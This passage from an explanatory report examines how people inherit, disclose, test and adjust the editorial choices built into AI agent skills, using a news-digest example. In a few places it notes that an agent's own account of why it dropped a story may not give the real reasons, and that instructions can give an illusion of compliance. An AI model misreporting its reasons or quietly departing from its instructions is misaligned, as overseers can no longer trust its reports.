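A declaration describes the skill as its author published it, but many people get theirs from a later copy that may have been changed. The simplest remedy is for anyone who changes a skill to record the changes. GW OSPO describes how Duncan Brown of Syracuse University adapted a general scientific writing skill for physicists and added a HISTORY.md file explaining how the new version was designed and what had changed. Other adopters delete the original author's name, so someone else has to work out where the copy came from.

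*SkillTrace* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares two skills by their wording, their code and commands, and their procedure. The procedure consists of what triggers the skill, the order of its steps, and the tools and files those steps use. A model extracts it when a skill enters the registry, and later comparisons don't need a model. The wording score is the number of distinct words that both skills contain, divided by the number that at least one contains, after removing common and standard terms. The code score is calculated the same way.

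To decide how much similarity is suspicious, the researchers scored pairs of skills that did the same job but had been written independently. They set separate thresholds for wording (0.172), code (0.139) and procedure (0.406), so that only 5% of these pairs exceeded each one. The tool flags a pair if any score reaches its threshold.

Suppose someone paraphrases the whole digest skill and publishes it under another name. If the wording score is 0.12 and the procedure score is 0.60, the results are about 0.7 and 1.5. The tool flags the pair because of the procedure score, although the wording score alone would have passed. The code score doesn't apply because the digest skill has no code.

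In a test with 820 copies and 751 unrelated pairs, the tool caught 88% of the copies, while a method that compared whole folders caught 68%. About 91% of the pairs the tool flagged were copies. Chen and colleagues then ran it on 36,446 public skills and found likely copies of 49 of the 50 popular skills they started from. Extracting a procedure costs about one cent per skill, so a registry could afford to check everything it lists. The researchers suggest registries could use the results to group related skills and warn people about outdated copies. They don't treat a match as proof of wrongdoing, since two people can arrive at the same procedure independently.

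The tool can show that the stranger's copy derives from the journalist's skill, but it isn't designed to show whether the two still make the same choices. The wording score ignores the order of words, so a copy that moved bystanders' videos above police statements would score the same as an exact copy. For that, the stranger needs a change summary, such as:

- Changed: bystanders' videos now rank above police statements.
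- Reason: a police account that the old order favoured turned out to be false.
- To undo: move bystanders' videos back to the bottom of the first list in `sources.md`.

SkillTrace doesn't produce such summaries, and Git's change history is a poor substitute. Git shows every altered line, so a reversed ranking is easy to miss among new headings and corrected spelling. The summary would matter most where Anthropic delivers a colleague's changes automatically, because adopters then never decide whether to accept a new version.

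### Telling people about a default

Disclosing a skill's choices before installation assumes that people will act on what they learn. Researchers have tested this assumption with defaults and found that a default often keeps much of its influence after people know about it.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, in *Warning* (2015), asked at least 758 Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, which records the medical care somebody wants if they become too ill to say. The form already had answers ticked, either for prolonging life or for comfort. Some participants learned about this before filling in the form. The others learned afterwards, and everyone then chose again on a blank form. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

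| When people learned about the default | Comfort ticked in advance | Prolonging life ticked in advance | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| After choosing, then chose again on a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

The warning reduced the gap by about two fifths. It also explained that other participants had received the opposite default, so people had little reason to take the ticked answers as advice. The default had no effect on a broader question about overall goals, where more than three quarters of every group chose comfort. People apparently had firm views on their overall goals but weaker ones on dialysis. An adopter may likewise know that they want local politics first but not have decided how far to trust a police statement.

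Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, in *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), found that defaults also remained effective after disclosure in quite different settings. In one experiment, they offered people on a university campus free hot chocolate. A sign stated whether it would come with or without whipped cream unless they asked otherwise. Without disclosure, 100% took the cream when it was the default and 6% when it wasn't. With a second sign explaining what the default was meant to do, the figures were 90% and 2%. Disclosure also did not weaken defaults in an imagined social network's privacy settings or in a choice of paid surveys.

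Steffel and colleagues think that people who learn about a default don't know how to counter its influence. They tend to think first of reasons to keep it, and those reasons weigh more heavily than the ones they think of next. The default had less effect when people were asked to say which option they preferred and why. For the digest skill, this suggests adding a question to the declaration: "When a police statement and a bystander's video disagree, which should the digest lead with, and why?"

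Disclosure may even make a default more appealing. In *Consumer Choice of Default Options*, a study of investment choices, people who received a disclosure saw the default as more of a recommendation. A declaration signed by a working journalist could have that effect on the stranger. Chew (2023), a conference poster on planning for future medical care, provides some evidence in the other direction. People who learned of a default that went against their own preference became more interested in recording their preferences, partly because they resented the pressure.

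Participants in these experiments could see the default all along, and the disclosure told them about its influence. The stranger installing the skill doesn't know that it ranks sources at all, so a declaration provides more basic information and could have a larger effect. The experiments mainly help predict what people do once they know about a default.

In the earlier example, 80% of adopters would have preferred another rule, but only 10% knew about the one they had, so 8% changed it. Suppose a declaration makes 60% of adopters aware of the rule, but only half of those who are aware of it and would prefer another make the change. Then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24%, of adopters change the rule, which is three times as many as before but well short of the 80% who would have preferred another.

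The stranger can also use a declaration without changing anything. Knowing that the digest puts police statements first, they can read its crime stories more sceptically or look for the video.

### What people want to know, and what they check

The closest evidence on what adopters want comes from a survey about system prompts. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people, most of whom used AI at least several times a week. Of these, 89% wanted some transparency about system prompts, including 21% who said it depended on the situation. One participant worried that hidden instructions give users a "false impression" that the answers are objective.

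People disagreed about how much they wanted to see. Across all the occasions in the survey, they chose the full text 27% of the time and a summary 23% of the time. The full text was the most popular option for a settings page, but people preferred a summary at the start of a new chat. The most popular times for disclosure were first use (60%), updates (55%) and whenever the user opened the settings (55%). A declaration at installation fits the first of these, and a change summary with each new version fits the second.

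Most participants (79%) also wanted some influence over the instructions, but only 8% wanted to edit them freely. Some said they didn't know enough to do it well. An adopter may therefore be more comfortable choosing between two rankings of sources than rewriting one. People would probably read less than they said they wanted in the survey.

Evidence on what people check before installing a skill looks less promising. Wen and colleagues ran a class activity with 22 students in two cybersecurity-focused courses. The students inspected three skills, each with a harmless script and a risk in its instructions or settings. One was meant to save assignment reminders, and its instructions had the agent add them to SKILL.md. Students who found nothing wrong with a script tended to conclude that the whole skill was safe.

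Eleven students also answered surveys before and after the activity. When first asked what they would check before approving a new tool or skill, seven mentioned other people's judgment, such as reviews or the source's reputation, and only one mentioned reading a skill's instructions. Afterward, all eleven said they could decide what should happen before somebody installs a skill, up from six. The group was small and reported its own confidence, and the researchers didn't measure whether the students' decisions improved.

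These students had training in security and still went to the code first. People with the same habit would find almost nothing to inspect in a digest skill with no code, and they might find that reassuring. A declaration at least shows them which sentences matter.

A label can also replace the reader's own judgment. Wen and colleagues had students write down a recommendation before running the scanner, so that they wouldn't just defer to its warnings. Some students used the warnings to rethink their recommendation, while others only reported the warnings.

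### What a declaration can miss

Authors can't declare choices they don't know they have made. The journalist may never have thought of ignoring the Spanish-language press as a decision. Positionality statements have the same weakness, since they depend largely on what people can notice about themselves.

Fixed headings help with this, because an author who has to fill in "Whom to name" will notice if there is no rule to report. The honest entry would be "no rule, so the model decides", which is useful to know and would apply to all five of the fact-checking and reporting skills discussed earlier. Someone else can also draft the declaration, as Claude does for Harvard's contributors, but a model may overlook a preference for official sources that it shares with the author. A colleague from another newsroom, or an adopter who has used the digest for a month, may be more likely to spot it.

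Long labels also go unread. In the survey by Neumann, Pi and Singh, participants who saw a drawback to transparency mostly mentioned too much information or impracticality. That is a good reason to keep the declaration to half a dozen entries and leave the details in the files. But a label can be useful even if few adopters read it, because a reviewer who finds that a popular skill has no naming rule can warn everyone else.

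*Prompt Governance?* raises a more basic objection. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh reviewed claims in 287 papers about what system-level instructions can achieve. For almost every goal, from safety to consistency, they found some papers reporting that instructions work and others reporting that they fail, with results depending on the model, phrasing, instruction order and conversation length. They warn of a "compliance illusion", in which instructions appear to satisfy a principle while the system's behaviour doesn't.

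Governments have already faced this problem with system prompts. A US executive order of July 2025 allows companies selling language models to federal agencies to disclose a system prompt as evidence that a model is ideologically neutral. Guidance issued that December doesn't clearly require anyone to test whether the prompt has that effect. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models comes closer to requiring such a test, since the model's evaluators receive the system prompt. But the code doesn't require a log of changes to the prompt, so the disclosed version can soon be out of date.

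The digest skill is open to the same criticism. Its author might declare that it never names people accused of minor offences, but the agent may not open the skill that morning, or may skip the rule. A careless author could also write an appealing declaration that has little to do with the instructions. The table's heading, "What the author decided", is therefore more accurate than "What the agent does". Neumann, Sargeant and Singh still recommend using the disclosed text as a starting point, along with keeping a record of versions and adding evidence about behaviour.

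### Who answers for an inherited choice

Suppose the editor of a neighbourhood newsletter publishes digests made with an old copy of the skill that has no naming rule, and one digest names a 19-year-old arrested for shoplifting. The editor didn't write the skill, the journalist has never heard of the newsletter, and the registry checked only for security problems.

It is not settled who is responsible. Qian and Yu (2026) argue in *When workers become 'skills'* that existing governance frameworks may not be enough to determine who is accountable when people's knowledge becomes reusable skills. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh describe a related difficulty with system prompts. Several parties add instructions, often without seeing each other's, and it can be unclear which of them has the power to correct a mistake.

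In this case the editor should answer to the 19-year-old, because the editor chose to publish the name and could have removed it. Holding adopters responsible may also make them more careful about defaults. In *Consumer Choice of Default Options*, people who were accountable for their decision were more likely to pick an investment strategy that matched their own attitude to risk.

It is hard to blame adopters for a choice they couldn't reasonably be expected to find. Authors should honestly describe the choices they know they have made. An open-source licence usually disclaims legal liability for damage, but it doesn't excuse an author who calls a skill neutral when it ranks every story by its effect on share prices. Authors have more responsibility if they can change other people's copies through automatic updates.

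A registry controls what people see before they install a skill, so it can reasonably ask authors to declare the skill's editorial choices, display the declaration on the install page and include it in the download. With a million skills, it can't judge those choices itself. Anyone who republishes a skill after removing the declaration and the author's name should take over the author's duty to explain the choices, because the next adopter has nobody else to ask.

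## Testing what a skill decides, and changing it

A declaration of choices covers only what the journalist decided. The stranger can find out what the agent does by giving it the same news with and without the digest skill and comparing the results. *Evaluating skills*, the Agent Skills standard's guide for authors, recommends this kind of test for any skill.

### The same stories, with and without the skill

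Live news changes between runs, so the stranger has to save some stories first. Suppose they collect 100 local events from last year's papers, each with an account from an official source and a conflicting one from a bystander. The agent writes a short item about each event, and the stranger records which account it leads with and who it names. They can separately test which stories the agent chooses, using saved headlines from past mornings.

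Only the skill should differ between the two runs:

- The model, the harness and their settings stay the same.
- The accounts appear in the same order. The official one comes first for half of the events, so that position doesn't favour either side.
- The request stays the same and doesn't hint at the skill's rules. *SkillAudit* (2026), which turns a skill into test tasks, keeps the skill's procedure out of the task text for this reason.
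- Each run starts in a new session, with nothing left over from earlier ones.

The stranger also has to decide how to load the skill, since Ying and colleagues found that agents open the file in only about half of runs. The stranger can call the skill by name to test its rules, or let the agent decide whether to open it to test how much installing the skill changes in ordinary use, which may be much less.

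A model can answer the same request differently each time, so one run per event isn't enough. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) ran every combination of task, model and instructions three times and kept the majority result. All three runs agreed in 93.4% of cases, but those were pass-or-fail data tasks, and choices between news sources may vary more. Taking the majority also keeps each event as one observation, so that 100 events aren't counted as 300.

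### Reading the result

In a hypothetical result, the agent leads with the same account with and without the skill for 70 of the 100 events. It leads with the official account only when it has the skill for 24 events, and only when it doesn't for the remaining 6.

If the skill had no effect on this choice, the 30 changes should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

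(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 18² / 30 = 10.8

If the skill had no effect, a value this large would turn up only about once in a thousand tests (*p* is about 0.001). The formula leaves out the 70 unchanged events, but they affect the size of the effect. The skill raised the share of items that led with an official account by 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 28).

So the skill almost certainly moves this agent towards official sources when accounts conflict. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a stranger who trusts court records more than videos may want this. Anyone who disagrees can change the skill. Because the events are a year old, the stranger can also check which account proved right. If the official account was wrong in 15 of the 24 events, the shift made the digest less accurate.

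The result also doesn't show how often the shift matters on an ordinary morning, because the stranger picked events with conflicting accounts. In *SkillSeam*, Kang (2026) measured a similar gap between targeted tests and ordinary use. When two skills claimed the same job and Kang asked an agent to check for a conflict, the agent reported a conflict in 14 of 16 cases. In ordinary tasks without that request, it broke the intended division of work in only 3 of 32.

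McNemar's test also misses changes that cancel out. In Huang's study, one version of the skills changed 39 results, turning 20 failures into passes and 19 passes into failures, and the test gave a *p* of 1. The stranger should therefore read the 30 changed items as well as count them.

An AI judge could compare the digests instead, without knowing which one came from the skill. This suits qualities such as clarity, but *SkillEval* (2026) warns that the order of the candidates can change a judge's verdict. A judge that favours official sources might also approve of a shift towards them. Counting sources and names avoids both problems.

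### Changing one thing at a time

The agent might lead with official accounts because they are more detailed, not because of who gave them. To check this with a swap test, the stranger labels one account "police" and the other "bystander", runs the agent on the pair, and then runs it again with the labels exchanged. An agent that judges the text will pick the same account both times, while one that follows the label will switch to the other account.

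Khan's and Song's teams used swaps like this to measure models' preferences. Running the swap with and without the skill shows what the skill adds. If the agent follows the police label in 40 of 100 pairs without the skill and 65 with it, the model's own leaning accounts for 40 and the skill for the other 25.

Swapping people's names takes more care. If the agent names a city councillor arrested for shoplifting but not a 19-year-old student, the difference may be justified because the councillor holds public office. A swap between two private people whose names suggest different ethnic backgrounds is easier to interpret, because few editors would defend treating them differently.

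Tests should also vary the wording of the request. Kang wrote 16 pairs of requests that meant the same thing, such as "record one personal expense" and "log one personal purchase". With one expense skill and one unrelated skill installed, the agent opened the expense skill first for both wordings in every pair. When Kang replaced the unrelated skill with a near-duplicate of the expense skill, of the same length, the agent opened a different skill first depending on the wording in 8 of the 16 pairs.

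To find the instruction responsible for a shift, the stranger can delete one and repeat the test. If deleting the source ranking removes the 18-point shift, the shift depended on that ranking.

In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Ding (2026) edited web-development skills in this way, deleting the positive rules, the prohibitions or the code examples. They used five cases in which a skill had helped. On average, only the prohibitions made a reliable difference. The average effect of the examples was close to zero because they raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pass rate by 8.3 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15.3.

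Deleting text also shortens the prompt, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so a deletion test changes both content and length. Yang and Ding measured the effect of length by giving the models an irrelevant skill of the same length as the real one. On average, the real skills lowered Sonnet 4's pass rate by 4.2 points and the irrelevant ones lowered it by 3.3, so most of the harm came from the extra text. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 1.3 and 0.2, so most of the harm came from what the skills contained. Length hardly matters when the stranger deletes one line, but someone who removes all of `sources.md` should replace it with unrelated text of the same length. For unrelated text, Huang used instructions for setting up office supplies.

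Deleting a rule can also leave the output unchanged even when the rule matters. If the skill has a rule that ranks police statements first and a sample digest that opens with one, removing either might change nothing, because the agent can still learn the order from the other. The stranger would have to remove both to see the rule's effect.

Testing 20 instructions separately at the usual significance threshold of 0.05 will produce about one false positive by chance. The basic test takes 600 runs (100 events, two conditions, three repeats), and deleting each of the 20 instructions in turn takes another 6,000. It makes more sense for an adopter to test the two or three instructions they care about, and for a registry or newsroom to test a popular skill once and publish the results.

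Published results go out of date quickly, though. Yang and Ding found almost no correlation between a skill's effect on one model and its effect on another. On one project, a database skill raised Sonnet 4's pass rate from 33% to 67% and cut DeepSeek's from 42% to 20%. Yang and Ding advise collecting new results whenever the skill, the project or the model changes. If the stranger keeps the 100 saved events, they can repeat the basic test on a new model without more preparation.

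### What the 2026 tools measure

Several tools already automate paired runs. SkillEvaluator, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, scores an agent with and without a skill on correctness, effectiveness, efficiency, security, and whether the agent loads the skill at the right times. In August 2026, NVIDIA reported results for more than 300 skills for its own products. Average correctness rose from 46 to 87 out of 100 with the skills. For 85% of the skills, the agent attempted each task only once, so the scores of individual skills are uncertain.

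NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* explains that each skill comes with its scores in a `BENCHMARK.md` file. ClawHub is also trying out a tab that shows such scores for skills from official organisations. Either would be a convenient place to publish editorial test results. The existing scores wouldn't reveal much about a digest, because they measure how well the agent's work matches expected answers supplied for each skill. If the journalist wrote those answers, a high score would mean the agent ranks sources as the journalist does.

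*SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) describes a tool that comes closer to testing individual rules. A model lists the rules in a skill, checks how well an agent followed each one, and decides whether a failure was the agent's fault or the skill's. In the paper's example, an agent uses the wrong shade of yellow in a spreadsheet. The agent is at fault if the rule gave the exact colour code, but the skill is at fault if the rule said only "yellow". "Use reliable sources" would also be too vague. But the tool judges a rule by its precision and not by whether it is good advice, so "always believe the police" could score very well.

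Other tools compare the steps an agent takes during a task. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared logs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without a skill on 49 software tasks. The average pass rate rose by only 0.3 points with the skills, but the logs showed 522 signs of their influence, such as extra checks, copied templates and unrequested files. The study ran each task once per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

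In that study, 84% of the differences between the logs arose while the agent was looking around or doing the main work, before it checked the result. The choices that shape a digest probably also begin early, when the agent decides what to search for. The stranger should save the list of pages the agent opened, since two digests can look alike even if one agent never visited the local paper's site.

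These tools were built for software and office work, and none of them scores which account an agent believes or whom it names.

### Showing choices while the agent works

Tests are occasional, but the stranger reads the digest every morning, and replies rarely name the skill behind them. Ending each reply with the skill's name and version would fix that. The harness is the best place to add this line, because it records which files the agent opened and doesn't depend on the model to report them.

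The skill can also have the agent log what it left out and why. An invented log for one morning might look like this:

| Left out | Rule | Where the rule is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrest of a film star | Celebrity news only on slow days | `SKILL.md`, "Choosing stories" |
| Name of a 19-year-old accused of shoplifting | No names for minor offences | `SKILL.md`, "Names" |
| Bystander's video of a police stop | Police statements rank higher | `sources.md`, first list |
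| Strike at the port | No rule; the model ranked it sixth | None |

The last row is useful because it separates the model's choices from the journalist's. But a log can cover only what the agent found, so stories in the Spanish-language press wouldn't appear in it. Adding the agent's searches to the log would make that gap easier to spot.

The model writes the reasons in the log, and they may not be the real ones. Gautam and colleagues judged agents by the files they produced rather than by their own reports of what they had done, and the same precaution is sensible here. The stranger can check a doubtful entry with a deletion test. If the story about the film star stays out of the digest after the celebrity rule is deleted, something else was keeping it out.

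The agent should ask the user before making a choice if *q* × *h* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the chance that the user would want a different choice, *h* is the harm if the agent gets it wrong, and *c* is the harm of interrupting the user. Suppose an interruption does 5 units of harm. If naming the 19-year-old has a 30% chance of being unwelcome and would then do 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 30, so the agent should ask. If swapping the fourth and fifth stories has a 50% chance of being unwelcome and would then do 2 units of harm, the expected harm is 1, so the agent shouldn't ask.

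Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but comparing them shows why a few questions are enough. An agent that asked about every contestable choice in the digest could easily raise ten questions in a morning, and the stranger would soon approve everything without reading. Saving each answer keeps the agent from asking again. If the digest runs at 6 a.m., when nobody is awake to answer, the agent needs a cautious fallback, such as leaving the name out and saying so.

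### Moving the choices into the adopter's own file

Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* divides skills into those that help the model do something it can't do reliably and those that record a team's preferences about work the model can already do. The digest skill does both. Its method for removing duplicate stories would suit anyone, but its ranking of sources reflects the journalist's preferences. The saved answers and other preferences could go in a local policy file, such as `news-policy.md`, so that the stranger could change them without editing the method in the skill.

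The division won't be perfect. For example, an instruction to read the first 20 headlines on each site favours whatever those sites put at the top, even though it looks like method.

An adopter who wants videos to rank first is safer removing the journalist's ranking than leaving it in and telling the agent that the local policy overrides the skill. Huang tested a similar instruction, which put the user's task above the skill. It fixed 12 of the 23 cases in which the models had succeeded without the skill but failed with it. It also caused 8 new failures and lost 4 cases in which the skill had helped, so the overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

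But edits to a skill's own files can disappear in an update. OpenClaw, the agent program that uses ClawHub, keeps local changes unless the user forces the update, and a forced update of all skills replaces the edited ones too. GitHub's *gh skill update* describes a similar option that restores the original text of any file the user has changed. According to Arch Linux's copy of *gh skill update*, the option keeps any files the user has added, so `news-policy.md` would survive. But if the stranger had also added the line in SKILL.md that tells the agent to read it, the update would remove that line, and the agent would probably go back to the journalist's ranking without warning.

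Another option is ClawHub's *Skill Updater*, which saves the user's changes separately and keeps them when a new version arrives. It had 264 downloads. The user should still read the updated file, because an old change can contradict a new instruction elsewhere in it.

The journalist can avoid most of this by leaving the ranking out of SKILL.md. On first use, the skill would copy a default policy into the stranger's own folder, and later versions would never overwrite it. The agent would then read only one ranking, which the stranger could edit safely. But the journalist's corrections wouldn't reach that copy, so a new version would have to notify the stranger when the default had changed and offer the new ranking.

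Someone who forks the skill instead should uninstall the original afterwards, because an agent with two near-identical skills may open either one, as Kang's test showed.

### A file of personal values

A policy file covers one skill, so an adopter with thirty skills might prefer to write down what matters to them once and have every agent consult it. The values-elicit skill, whose ClawHub install page is titled *Values*, helps people do this through an interview.

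The interview can start when a user talks about a strong feeling, a role model or a hard choice and seems willing to go deeper. The agent first asks what the person finds meaningful in it. It then drafts three to six "attention policies", short descriptions of what the person pays attention to when living that way, and refines them with the user. It asks one question about what gets in the way, then saves the result as a "values card", along with a transcript, and adds the card to `VALUES.md`.

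The author has tried to limit the questions. The agent shouldn't start an interview while the user is busy with another task, and if it is unsure, it asks only once. It tells the user where the finished card is saved and that they can edit it, but doesn't ask them to confirm it. This keeps the interview short, but the agent may save a description of the user's values that the user hasn't read in full.

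The first time the skill runs, the agent looks for `USER.md`, a profile that other agents read. If it finds one that doesn't mention `VALUES.md`, it asks whether to add an instruction to consult that file when ranking, voting, drafting opinions or taking stances for the user. The instruction also mentions Habermolt. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes Habermolt as a platform where agents learn their users' views and deliberate on their behalf.

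A single "yes" can therefore affect many later decisions. In an audit dated 8 May, ClawHub's *Values* (2026) passes the skill but warns that future agents may use the saved values in recommendations and rankings. It advises users to approve the instruction only if they want this, to check `VALUES.md` from time to time, and to delete anything that shouldn't influence other agents. The warning is more useful than the security scans of the digest skill because it describes how the skill could change decisions elsewhere.

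Suppose the stranger is interviewed the evening after a quarrel with their brother, and the card describes loyalty to family. Months later, an agent compiling the news might rank a story about care homes higher because of that card. The stranger would understand the reason no better than they did with the journalist's ranking, even though the card is partly in their own words.

Values are also a poor substitute for specific rules. "Listen to the people affected" might favour the bystander's video or the police officer who was also there, and the model has to decide which. The interview also reflects its author's judgment that values are best expressed as things a person attends to. For the digest, a line in `news-policy.md` about police statements and videos is easier to check, because the stranger can rerun the 100 saved events with the line in place and see whether the agent follows it.
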